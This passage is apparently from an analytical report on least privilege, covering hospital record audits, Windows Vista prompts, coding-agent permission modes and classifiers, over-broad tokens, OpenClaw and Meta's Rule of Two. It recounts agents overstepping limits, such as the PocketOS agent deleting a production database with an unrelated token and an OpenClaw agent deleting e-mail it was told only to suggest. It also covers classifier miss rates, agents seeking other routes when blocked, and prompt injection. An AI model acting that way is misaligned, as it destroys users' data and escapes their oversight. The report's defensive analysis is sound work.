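The difference is far too large to be chance. Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomized but also say the center selected the warned employees randomly, and they don't explain how. Biased selection could account for some of the gap between 2 and 40 percent, but it would have to be extreme to account for all of it. One of the researchers worked at Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, so a replication by researchers without a commercial interest would be welcome.

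In terms of the bank model of audits and penalties, the e-mail raised employees' estimate of their chance of getting caught. It mentioned no punishment, although most employees could presumably imagine one. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at a Taiwanese medical center, fits this reading. It found that the more monitoring employees perceived, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to comply. The survey used a convenience sample from one hospital and measured only intentions.

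Everyone in the trial had already snooped, so it doesn't show that warnings stop people from snooping for the first time. It also counted only what the monitoring system could detect. Nearly all the repeat accesses by unwarned staff were to the same patient's record as before, which suggests that many were following one person, perhaps a relative or a colleague, rather than browsing. A warned employee could have asked a friend on the patient's ward to look instead, and the system might not have detected it.

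Even so, the warning took hardly any staff time and didn't delay anyone's treatment, which is rare among the reforms organizations have tried. The center was still using the e-mails four years later, when Jiang and colleagues published their results.

### How many accesses anyone can review

The trial's monitoring system had already done the difficult part by picking out 444 people. Michigan's record system logged more than 4 million entries in one week. Fabbri and LeFevre found that hospitals typically gave many more people access to a record than had a reason to read it, and relied on the log to catch misuse. But staff usually examined the log by hand, after a complaint or when the patient was famous.

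Fabbri and LeFevre tried to reduce the number of accesses that need review by using software to explain them. The software looks for a chain of database entries linking the patient to the person who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why Dave read her record. If Nurse Nick works with Dave, that explains Nick's access too. The software finds the chains that account for many accesses, and an administrator approves them. This method explained more than 94 percent of the accesses in the log.

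The remaining six percent of 4 million entries is still 240,000 a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 500 people working full time. Grouping entries from the same visit to a record would reduce the work, but probably not enough for a privacy office to handle it.

An explanation doesn't prove that the purpose was legitimate, either. One example explanation is that the user had opened the record before. This makes sense for a doctor following a patient, but it would also have explained nearly all of the repeat accesses in the e-mail trial. A pediatrics clerk who looks up a neighbor's child might pass as a colleague of the child's doctor. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists the limited context in logs and the lack of validated measures of success among the weaknesses of this early research.

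Patients can do some of the reviewing. Norway's public health portal shows people which hospital employees have opened their record, according to Helsenorge's *Patient records*. Each patient has only one record to check, and may recognize a former husband's name that would mean nothing to an auditor. But patients won't know most of the people listed, such as the radiologist who read an X-ray, so they need explanations like Michigan's to make sense of the list.

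Overrides should be easier to review than a whole log as long as they are rare, because the system has already separated them from ordinary access. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study, found that a large hospital could not feasibly audit all its overrides and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. In Buenos Aires, spending five minutes on each of the 3.1 million accesses that required a reason would have taken nearly 130 full-time reviewers. One reviewer could have checked fewer than 1 in 100 of them, but could have checked every exception if the rules had covered all but one access in a thousand.

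So the ordinary permissions have to be broad enough to make exceptions rare. A nutrition department with a proper permission for its patients is easier to supervise than one whose staff have to type a reason into a window about 200,000 times a year, even though the broader permission can look like a retreat from least privilege. But rules for the three kinds of everyday work found in Buenos Aires would have removed only about 15 percent of the 3.1 million exceptions. To remove most of the rest, the hospital would have had to know who was on each patient's care team, and keeping a register of that up to date takes clinicians' time.

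Automatic e-mails don't solve the problem. The trial's warning went to a few hundred people over seven months, and it was probably startling to receive. If the Buenos Aires hospital had sent one for every access that required a reason, its 7,500 employees would have received an average of about 400 each in a year and would soon have deleted them unread.

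## Coding agents and the permission prompt

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads, writes and runs software, usually on a programmer's own computer. The programmer's main protection has been a prompt that requires approval before the agent does anything risky. Like the hospital staff in Buenos Aires, many programmers soon learned to click through it. Microsoft had the same problem with Windows Vista nearly twenty years earlier.

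### Prompts in Windows Vista

*A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify* (2005), a Microsoft Research paper, called conformance with least privilege on Windows "frighteningly low". Most people ran as administrators all the time because software makers assumed that every user was one, and many of their programs failed under an ordinary account. As a result, a malicious program that took over any application took over the whole computer.

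Windows Vista introduced User Account Control. A computer's owner was still an administrator, but her programs ran with ordinary rights until one tried to change the system. Windows then showed a prompt, and one click gave the program full rights.

In October 2008, Fathi published Microsoft's figures on the results in *User Account Control*. In Vista's first months, users saw a prompt in half of their sessions, and 775,312 different programs and installers produced one. By August 2008, the number of programs had fallen to 168,149, and prompts appeared in a third of sessions. The share of sessions with prompts probably fell partly because people installed less software as their machines aged. But customers hated the prompts, which gave software makers good reason to stop demanding rights their programs didn't need. Getting software makers to change their programs was the feature's main success,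 and it didn't depend on anyone reading a prompt carefully.

Few people read the prompts carefully. Users approved 89 percent of prompts in Vista and 91 percent after its first major update. In one of Microsoft's laboratory studies, only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010), in *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, studied 45 users of Vista and its successor, Windows 7. All 45 worked in an administrator account, and 69 percent did not use the prompts correctly. Most knew that a lower-privilege account would stop them from doing things, but 91 percent didn't know what it would protect them from. The sample was small, but the finding about administrator accounts fits Fathi's figure that, outside companies and families using parental controls, 75 percent of machines had a single account with full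 administrator rights.

Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* set out four levels for Windows 7, from a prompt at every system change to none at all. The new default dropped prompts for changes that users made to Windows' own settings but kept them for changes by other programs. Microsoft claimed that Windows 7 would prompt users 29% less often (Computerworld, *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*). After critics objected to the removal of one prompt, Microsoft agreed that any attempt to change the prompt settings would produce a prompt (Prince, 2009). Otherwise a malicious program might have turned the warnings off unnoticed.

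### What a coding agent can reach

The language model in a coding agent only produces text. A program on the programmer's computer sends the model a request, such as fixing a failing test, and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps an instruction to open a file. The program carries out the call and returns the result, and the model replies with another call. This repeats until the task is finished or the model replies with a question. A permission prompt interrupts this loop just before the program carries out a call.

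Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. In a typical session, the user wrote about four requests, and each led to around ten actions, though sometimes more than a hundred. A programmer who wanted to check every action would therefore have to check about 40 in a typical session.

The agent usually runs under the programmer's own account, so without further limits it can open any file she can. It can also use the network and, through the command line, start any program on the machine, including ones that delete files or change a remote server. It can often find credentials, because programmers keep them in configuration files. Many of these are tokens, strings of characters that a program uses in place of a password.

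*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example involving GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. With one common type of token, an agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. The user could make a token for just that task. But her next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. So she makes one broad token and leaves it in place. She will probably use much of that access over a month, but very little of it in any single task.

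### From asking every time to never asking

Claude Code now has settings for most levels of supervision between full and none. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, also has an automatic reviewer and a full-access mode.

| Setting | What the agent does without asking | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Reads files, runs a few harmless commands | The user approves or refuses |
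| Allow-list | Also runs commands that match the user's rules | The user approves or refuses |
| Sandbox | Works freely inside a chosen folder and with approved websites | The operating system blocks it, and the user can make an exception |
| Auto mode | Reads files, edits the project, and does whatever a second model judges safe | The second model blocks it, and the agent looks for another way |
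| No checks | Everything | Nothing is left over |

Allow-lists can grant broad access even though they look like ordinary least privilege. The user names the commands she trusts, but some commands can do anything. If she allows every command that begins with "python", the agent can write a Python script that deletes her files and then run it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of people using the agent from the command line had written a rule of this kind for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed a general programming language, which is nearly the same thing. Many of these users may have thought they were granting narrow access.

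The most permissive setting has the discouraging name "dangerously skip permissions", yet a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

The Vista prompts had at least pushed software makers to fix their programs, and a fixed program stopped showing prompts to any of its users. A coding agent writes new commands for each task, so there is no equivalent program to fix. Users annoyed by the prompts loosened their settings instead.

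### What a high approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. The company attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the company put the acceptance rate at 97 percent.

An approval rate says little about attention by itself, because most requests deserve approval. Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the chance that the user refuses a dangerous one, and *r* the chance that she refuses a harmless one, perhaps because she would rather do it another way. Then

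approval rate = 1 − [*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *r*].

Suppose that 1 request in 100 is dangerous. A user who refuses every dangerous request and 2 percent of the harmless ones approves 97 percent of requests and is an excellent safeguard. A user who refuses only 14 percent of the dangerous requests and 3 percent of the harmless ones also approves 97 percent, but is nearly useless as a safeguard. Microsoft's figures of 89 and 91 percent were ambiguous for the same reason.

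Anthropic also points out that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which shows that they were willing to say no. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, so comparing a plan with a request to run one command isn't fair.

To measure how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but part of it may reflect who was still being tested at that point, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth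 prompt sooner.

The testers were working in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose. A programmer connected to her company's live database might be more careful, but she might also be more tired, and she wouldn't know that anyone was evaluating her. Even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

### A second model in place of the user

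Auto mode hands most approvals to another language model, which acts as a classifier. Claude Code can read files and edit the project without review, since the programmer can undo edits using the project's saved history. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. When auto mode starts, Claude Code also suspends broad rules such as the one for Python, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

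The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from this input so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward approving an action. In one case inside the company, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the classifier blocked the agent from assigning a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Least privilege would forbid that role, and a hurried person could easily have missed the difference.

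Each action first goes through a fast check that blocks anything doubtful. A slower check then reviews only the blocked actions. Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Type of error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | Let it through | 6.6% | 17% |
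| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Let it through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check makes the system tolerable to use, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure is the most relevant, but it is also the least precise because it represents only about nine misses among 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any actions that nobody noticed.

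In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A better list of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this mistake, which people also make about each other's instructions.

In March Anthropic said that auto mode was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviewed every action. The August experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had let through, so using both would have caught 943.

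Anthropic also offers some weaker evidence. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. People chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Auto mode's percentage would also be lower if the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in that mode. In an outside test of prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads, no attack succeeded against the company's latest models in auto mode. But only about 1 attack in 1,000 succeeded with no checks at all, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection.

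The software company Gusto found that the classifier blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions. False alarms alone could explain this figure, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is effective. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 40 actions has about a 15 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. False alarms do little damage, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task, and the user gets a prompt only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

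On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other apps. Asking for permission every time had been the default for about a year and a half. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether experienced users keep watch

Programmers were moving away from approving each step well before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

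One explanation is that trust grows with experience. Another is that the people who reach 750 sessions were different from the start. The data covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so those users must have averaged at least about five sessions a day. Users this active would lose the most time to permission prompts. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session onward.

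Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is everything the agent does after a user's message until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had switched from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users don't step in much more often.

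The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of the interruptions look like ordinary direction of a worker. They are good evidence that experienced users pay attention to whether the work is going well, but much weaker evidence that these users would spot a dangerous command in time.

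People also supervised harder tasks less. Among businesses and developers using Anthropic's models in their own software, people had some involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex. Only 0.8 percent of all tool calls appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to a coding session of 40 actions, a prompt shown only for irreversible actions would appear about once in three sessions, which is rare enough for people to read it. But those actions are hard to recognize, because a command's text often doesn't show whether the command can be undone.

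### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live data its customers relied on. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

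Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the PocketOS founder's account. The agent sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the database, to delete a storage volume. It used a token that PocketOS had made for managing internet domain names. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

The task didn't require this permission, and neither did the token's original purpose. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* explains that Railway offered only a few kinds of token, and even the narrowest could do anything within one environment. A customer who wanted a script to change domain settings in production had to give it the power to delete production data. The broad access was therefore easier for Railway to provide, but nobody at PocketOS needed it. PocketOS couldn't have gotten a narrower token, though it could have kept this one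 somewhere the agent couldn't read it.

A permission prompt might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reproduces the Railway command. It contains the word "volumeDelete", which should alarm an attentive reader, but identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Someone who expected the agent to delete a test volume could have read the whole command and still approved it. Interrupting the agent would hardly have helped either, because the deletion took only nine seconds.

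Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs and said it was reassessing how finely customers could limit their tokens' permissions.

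The 48-hour delay reduces the damage a token can do without reducing its permissions. This works very well for deletions, because customers keep the convenience of a broad token and don't have to wait. But it doesn't stop an agent from using a broad token to read private data and send it elsewhere, and nobody can undo a disclosure. To guard against that, Railway would need the narrower tokens.

### The work a sandbox blocks

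A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can affect, whatever the commands look like. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the version in Claude Code. The agent can read and change files in its working folder and run programs there without asking. The operating system stops it from changing files elsewhere, and a separate program blocks connections to websites that the user hasn't approved. These limits apply to every program the agent starts, so it can't use a Python script to get around them, as it could with an allow-list.

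A coding agent needs limits on both its network access and its file access. With unrestricted network access, it could send out any secret it can read. If it could change any file, it might rewrite the settings that keep it off the network.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. At that rate, a session that would have produced 40 prompts produces about six. Users are more likely to read six prompts than 40, and a careless approval can do less harm.

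The sandbox mostly blocks work on other systems. An agent can rewrite a program and run its tests without leaving the folder, but it can't install the program on a company's server, inspect a live database, or download a component from an unapproved site. This work is growing, as the share of Claude Code sessions spent on operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14 percent in October 2025 to 21 percent in April 2026 in Anthropic's analysis. Many of those sessions, though not all, would need exceptions to the sandbox, and someone has to set up each one.

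An exception can also grant more than the user intends. If a PocketOS programmer had approved connections to Railway so that an agent could manage domain names, the sandbox would also have allowed the deletion. A sandbox on the programmer's computer can't make up for a service that issues only broad tokens. Anthropic came to treat approving a website as permitting everything the agent could do there.

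One solution is to let the agent use a credential without holding it. In the online version of Claude Code, the agent works in a sandbox on a remote computer, and the user's GitHub token stays outside. To save code to GitHub, the agent sends the change to an intermediary program, which checks that the change is for the branch the user chose, adds the token, and passes the request on. This lets the agent do its job without having a token it could misuse. But someone has to write an intermediary for every service the agent uses and know in advance which requests it should accept.

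Anthropic described sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance. Auto mode may have become the default instead because its classifier needs almost no setup and lets the agent work on other systems. But auto mode lacks a strict sandbox's main advantage, a firm limit on the damage from a mistake. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment.

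The possible damage has meanwhile grown. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude was now routinely given enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which Anthropic would have refused a year earlier. It argued that failures had become less likely and that its developers got more done. The risk can rise even if both are true. If the chance of a serious mistake falls tenfold and the damage it could do grows a hundredfold, the expected harm grows tenfold.

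## Company agents that inherit existing accounts

Companies also use AI agents to answer customers, process invoices and maintain computer systems. Each agent needs access to the company's software, and the quickest way to provide it is to reuse a person's existing account or role. These accounts usually have far more access than anyone uses. Companies had run ordinary programs under broad accounts for years before they used AI agents, and two widely quoted figures describe the excess access that resulted.

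### What the 1 percent figure measures

A company that rents computers from a cloud provider has to give permissions to people and programs, both of which providers call identities. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* drew on more than 500 risk assessments and found that identities used only 1 percent of the permissions they held. Programs outnumbered people ten to one and used less than 5 percent of their permissions. More than 80 percent of the programs had used none in 90 days.

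The method compares the permissions an identity holds with the ones it has used. Microsoft didn't explain how it averaged the results, and the choice of average can greatly change the figure. Suppose ten programs hold 100 permissions each and use 50, while one administrator holds 40,000 and uses 300. Together they use 800 of 41,000 permissions, or 2 percent, but the average of their individual percentages is 46 percent.

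Either method would probably have given Microsoft a low figure. More than half of the identities were "super admins" with every permission on every resource, and more than 60 percent had been inactive for 90 days. The 1 percent figure therefore reflects administrators and inactive accounts more than it reflects a typical working program.

The percentage also falls whenever cloud providers add services. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) counted 51,000 permissions, 22 percent more than the year before, so an administrator who held all of them and did the same work would have used a smaller share. The report says 2 percent were used, but this may be the share of permissions used by anyone at all rather than the share each identity used. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90 percent of identities used less than 5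 percent of their permissions, which is a different measure again, so the three figures don't show a trend.

Microsoft was selling software that removes unused permissions, and its 2023 report ends by offering a trial. Other security companies have also found that most permissions go unused. According to Dark Reading, Permiso found that users and roles overall used 5.3 percent of their permissions. Even the vendors of tools that check cloud systems for risky settings used only 11 percent of the permissions their customers gave them. Dark Reading attributes this to services usually requesting everything they might ever need so that nobody has to ask for more later.

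### A default setting at GitHub

GitHub also runs automated workflows for its users. A workflow might test every proposed change to a program and then publish the new version. For each run, GitHub issues a temporary token that lets the workflow read or change the project's repository.

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, classified 99.8 percent of 447,238 workflows as over-privileged because their files lacked a setting that controls the token's permissions. Only 900 workflows had the setting. The study didn't observe which permissions the workflows used, so the 99.8 percent is the share left on GitHub's default, which at the time let them change anything in the repository, including the code. GitHub had introduced the finer settings only in 2021.

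The sample also favored workflows with a reason to write, because it came from repositories where workflows made changes or used GitHub's programming interface. Some needed write access, but most probably still had too much, since a workflow that only posts comments could also rewrite the code. GitHub could have restricted workflows as its competitor GitLab did, giving them no write access to code unless a developer set up a key.

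In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for workflows in new accounts and left existing accounts unchanged (GitHub, 2023). New repositories inherited their organization's setting, so a company that had joined earlier could keep creating repositories with the old default. GitHub later explained that switching old workflows to read-only might break some that "just work". It released a free tool that monitors a workflow run and recommends the permissions the workflow needs.

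Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, show how slowly people narrow access when the default doesn't do it for them. They followed 18,938 workflows in active repositories created before 2023. The share that declared no permissions fell from 84.7 percent in December 2022 to 74.9 percent in September 2024. At that pace, the remaining workflows would take more than 13 years to declare permissions.

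Developers of newer projects may be no more diligent. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2 percent of a sample of about 380 workflows declared no permissions. Each of those workflows could have changed the code under the old default, but would get a read-only token under the new one. The change therefore helped most where developers declared no permissions. None of these studies compares new repositories with old ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

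Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, compared the permissions recorded in the build logs of 2,000 popular projects with an estimate of what each workflow's components required. It reported that 93 percent of projects had at least one workflow with too much access. However, its breakdown of the projects adds up to only about 76 percent, so it's safer to say "most". Of the projects that had tried to limit their tokens, 36 percent still granted too much, either because the permissions didn't match what the components needed or because one setting covered a whole workflow.

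A workflow consists of jobs, and the steps in each job share a token. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025; since updated with workflows collected in October 2026) counted a job as over-privileged if any step held a permission that only another step needed. By this standard, 46.3 percent of 12,915 jobs were over-privileged. Much of the excess was harmless. The researchers ran 39 jobs, nearly all over-privileged, but only 14 remained so after they disregarded three permissions to read material already public in a public repository.

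| Study | What counted as excess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koishybayev and colleagues | The workflow kept GitHub's broad default | 99.8% of workflows |
| Palo Alto Networks | The token allowed more than the components seemed to need | 93% of projects, in at least one workflow |
| Huang and Lin | The workflow declared no permissions | 74.9% of workflows in 2024 |
| Moazen and colleagues | A step held a permission only another step needed | 46.3% of jobs |

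The results get smaller down the table mainly because the studies measured different things, so the decline isn't evidence that the problem has halved. Attackers still use excess permissions. In 2026, according to Moazen and colleagues, malicious code in one step of a job took the job's token and used its write permission to save stolen secrets in the victim's own repository.

According to InfoQ (2026), many of the security changes GitHub made between March and July 2026 alter defaults rather than add options. For example, npm, GitHub's library of shared JavaScript code, now makes a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours after its e-mail address changes. This gives the real owner time to notice a theft, while a legitimate user waits at most three days.

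### How an agent inherits access

Suppose a sales manager has 200 permissions in her company's software and uses eight of them in a typical quarter. She wants an agent to write a weekly summary of open deals. The task requires two permissions, one to read deals and one to create a document.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses her login, or a token that carries all her rights, and other systems treat its requests as hers. This gives the agent 198 permissions it doesn't need, perhaps including one to delete customers. The logs may show her name beside everything it does.

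The company could instead create an account for the agent and give it her role. This makes the agent's actions easier to trace, but the role contains the same 200 permissions, and the agent keeps them if she changes jobs. Banks had the same problem when they copied a colleague's permissions for a new employee.

Both methods copy a set of permissions that someone assembled for a person, including those for her rare duties and old projects. Nobody chooses permissions for the agent individually, so every unused one carries over. An agent with its own identity starts with no permissions, and someone has to add the two it needs. As usual, the manager will complain if the agent lacks a permission but not if it has 198 extra ones.

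An agent with its own identity can still end up with too much access. In guidance published in July 2026, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the agent only needs to look at things. When the team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the team grants more access than it intended instead of redesigning the role.

A separate identity also creates a problem when many people share the agent. If it works for the whole company, it may need to read salaries for the payroll office and contracts for the lawyers. An intern could then ask it for the chief executive's salary. The agent would be using its own authority for someone who lacks it, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a system should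 check whose authority the agent is using each time it acts. The payroll system would then allow the intern's request only if both the agent and the intern had permission.

When an agent acts as the user, an intern can't use it to see anything the intern couldn't already see. A token that carries only two of a manager's permissions would also be fine for an agent that writes her weekly summary. The danger comes from delegating all of a user's permissions, which usually happens when a service offers only broad tokens or when narrowing them takes too long.

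### Permission data from companies

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much access agents could inherit. It examined 2.4 million users of business applications, who held 3.6 billion permissions, or about 1,500 each. Over 90 days, they used less than 4 percent of those permissions. More than a third of users could do something irreversible, such as deleting records.

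Oso sells software that controls agents' permissions, and its data came from its own customers. It says these customers have unusually advanced access controls, so other companies' controls may be worse. Oso counts services and AI agents as users along with people, which makes the headline about "corporate workers" slightly imprecise. The 90-day window also misses access that users need only rarely.

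Oso's method understates the excess in one respect, because it counts a permission as a type of action on a type of record. A salesperson who can open 500 customer files and opens one has used 100 percent of that permission, even though an agent using her account could read the other 499.

Oso argues that companies could tolerate this excess because people have little time to explore their access and often don't know what it lets them do, whereas an agent works faster and may try every tool it has. The argument serves Oso's interests, but it is sound as far as it goes. An agent that gets stuck will often look for another route, and it may find an old permission that no employee remembers, much as the PocketOS agent found a token meant for another purpose.

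Cequence Security, another vendor, and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran a survey that asked about agents directly. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports that two-thirds of agents relied on broader standing permissions, which companies reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Yet 94 percent of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary.

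These answers don't strictly contradict each other. A manager may believe an agent needs broad standing access because its work is unpredictable. But that belief needs evidence, and only 34 percent of respondents said they checked an agent's authorization when it tried to act. Randolph Barr, Cequence's chief information security officer, thinks the confidence usually comes from following a procedure. Staff fill in the form, agree to the rules, and then assume the agent is secure.

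The survey also found that 65 percent had seen an agent act outside its intended role. For 29 percent this had a measurable effect on the business, and the other 36 percent caught it just in time. Alger doesn't give the number of respondents or say how Cequence chose them. The figures also don't show how often excess permissions were the cause, because an agent can exceed its role using only permissions it needs. For example, an agent that needs to send e-mail for its work could send a customer a foolish message.

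Oso also cites a finding by the security company CyberArk that 45 percent of enterprises apply the same privileged-access controls to agents as to people. Oso presents this as a risk, but it could equally mean that those companies put agents through the strict checks they use for administrators.

There is less independent evidence. The university studies of GitHub measured real configurations, but of workflows rather than agents. Surapani and colleagues, who excluded vendor marketing from their review of 89 sources, concluded that few documented deployments reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and let someone contest them afterwards. Their conclusion is about published designs, so it can't be used to estimate what share of companies grant agents too much access. The vendors' percentages, though not very good, are the best available figures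 on company practice.

### OpenClaw and the whole computer

OpenClaw, which first appeared in November 2025, is a free personal assistant that people run on their own computers. Users connect it to a language model and give it their files and account credentials. They can then ask it by chat to answer e-mail, arrange a calendar, run commands or control devices in their homes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users let such agents trade stocks.

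Users gained an assistant that could combine these things in ways nobody had designed in advance. If a user asks for next week's weather in a spreadsheet, the agent finds the user's location in its notes, gets the forecast and writes the file. It can also extend itself by installing "skills", which are instructions and programs written by other people. By May 2026 more than 360,000 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub, making it the sixth most popular there. Few programs have attracted this much interest so quickly, though bookmarks don't show how many people use it.

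OpenClaw's broad access also made it dangerous. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 published security flaws in its first months, five of them critical. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. A malicious skill could do little in a weather app with no other access, but in OpenClaw it may be able to reach the user's e-mail and passwords.

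Some accidents involved no attacker. That same month Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described on social media how her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her e-mail. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The inbox was large, and she believed the agent had lost this instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

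Suggesting deletions requires only permission to read. If the agent had only had that permission, forgetting the instruction would have done no harm. Pirch and colleagues make the same point about the safety rules in OpenClaw's configuration files. The model reads these rules as text, and later text can lead it to ignore them, whereas a separate program enforces permissions.

OpenClaw's marketplace then began scanning skills with VirusTotal, and *Wired* reported that Meta and other technology companies had told staff to keep OpenClaw off work machines. Other developers released safer versions, including IronClaw, which limits access to files and tools more strictly, and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs the agent inside a sandbox.

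Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, these two alternatives and a minimal version called Nanobot. Several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents put the user's instructions and outsiders' text in the same input to the model, which makes prompt injection easier. In all four, the component that handled incoming text had the same privileges as the one that controlled access to files, so an attacker who took over the first could bypass the second. The researchers thought established techniques from operating systems could fix many of the flaws, though some of the agents' abilities would remain insecure by design.

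The restricted versions haven't displaced the original. In May 2026, OpenClaw was still the most popular general-purpose assistant in the study, probably because, as Pirch and colleagues observe, an agent's usefulness is closely tied to the breadth of its features. Someone who installs an assistant to handle whatever comes up can't list its permissions in advance and doesn't want a version that keeps refusing requests.

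### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta proposed a simple limit on agents, which it called the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent with all three properties can read a malicious message, follow its instructions to collect private data, and send the data out. Removing any one property breaks this sequence. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule's main attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to predict which message will be malicious.

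Meta's rule also prevents an agent from doing some very ordinary jobs alone, such as answering a customer who asks an online shop where her parcel is. The agent has to read her message, which is untrusted because anyone can write to the shop. It also has to look up her order and address, which are private, and send a reply outside the company.

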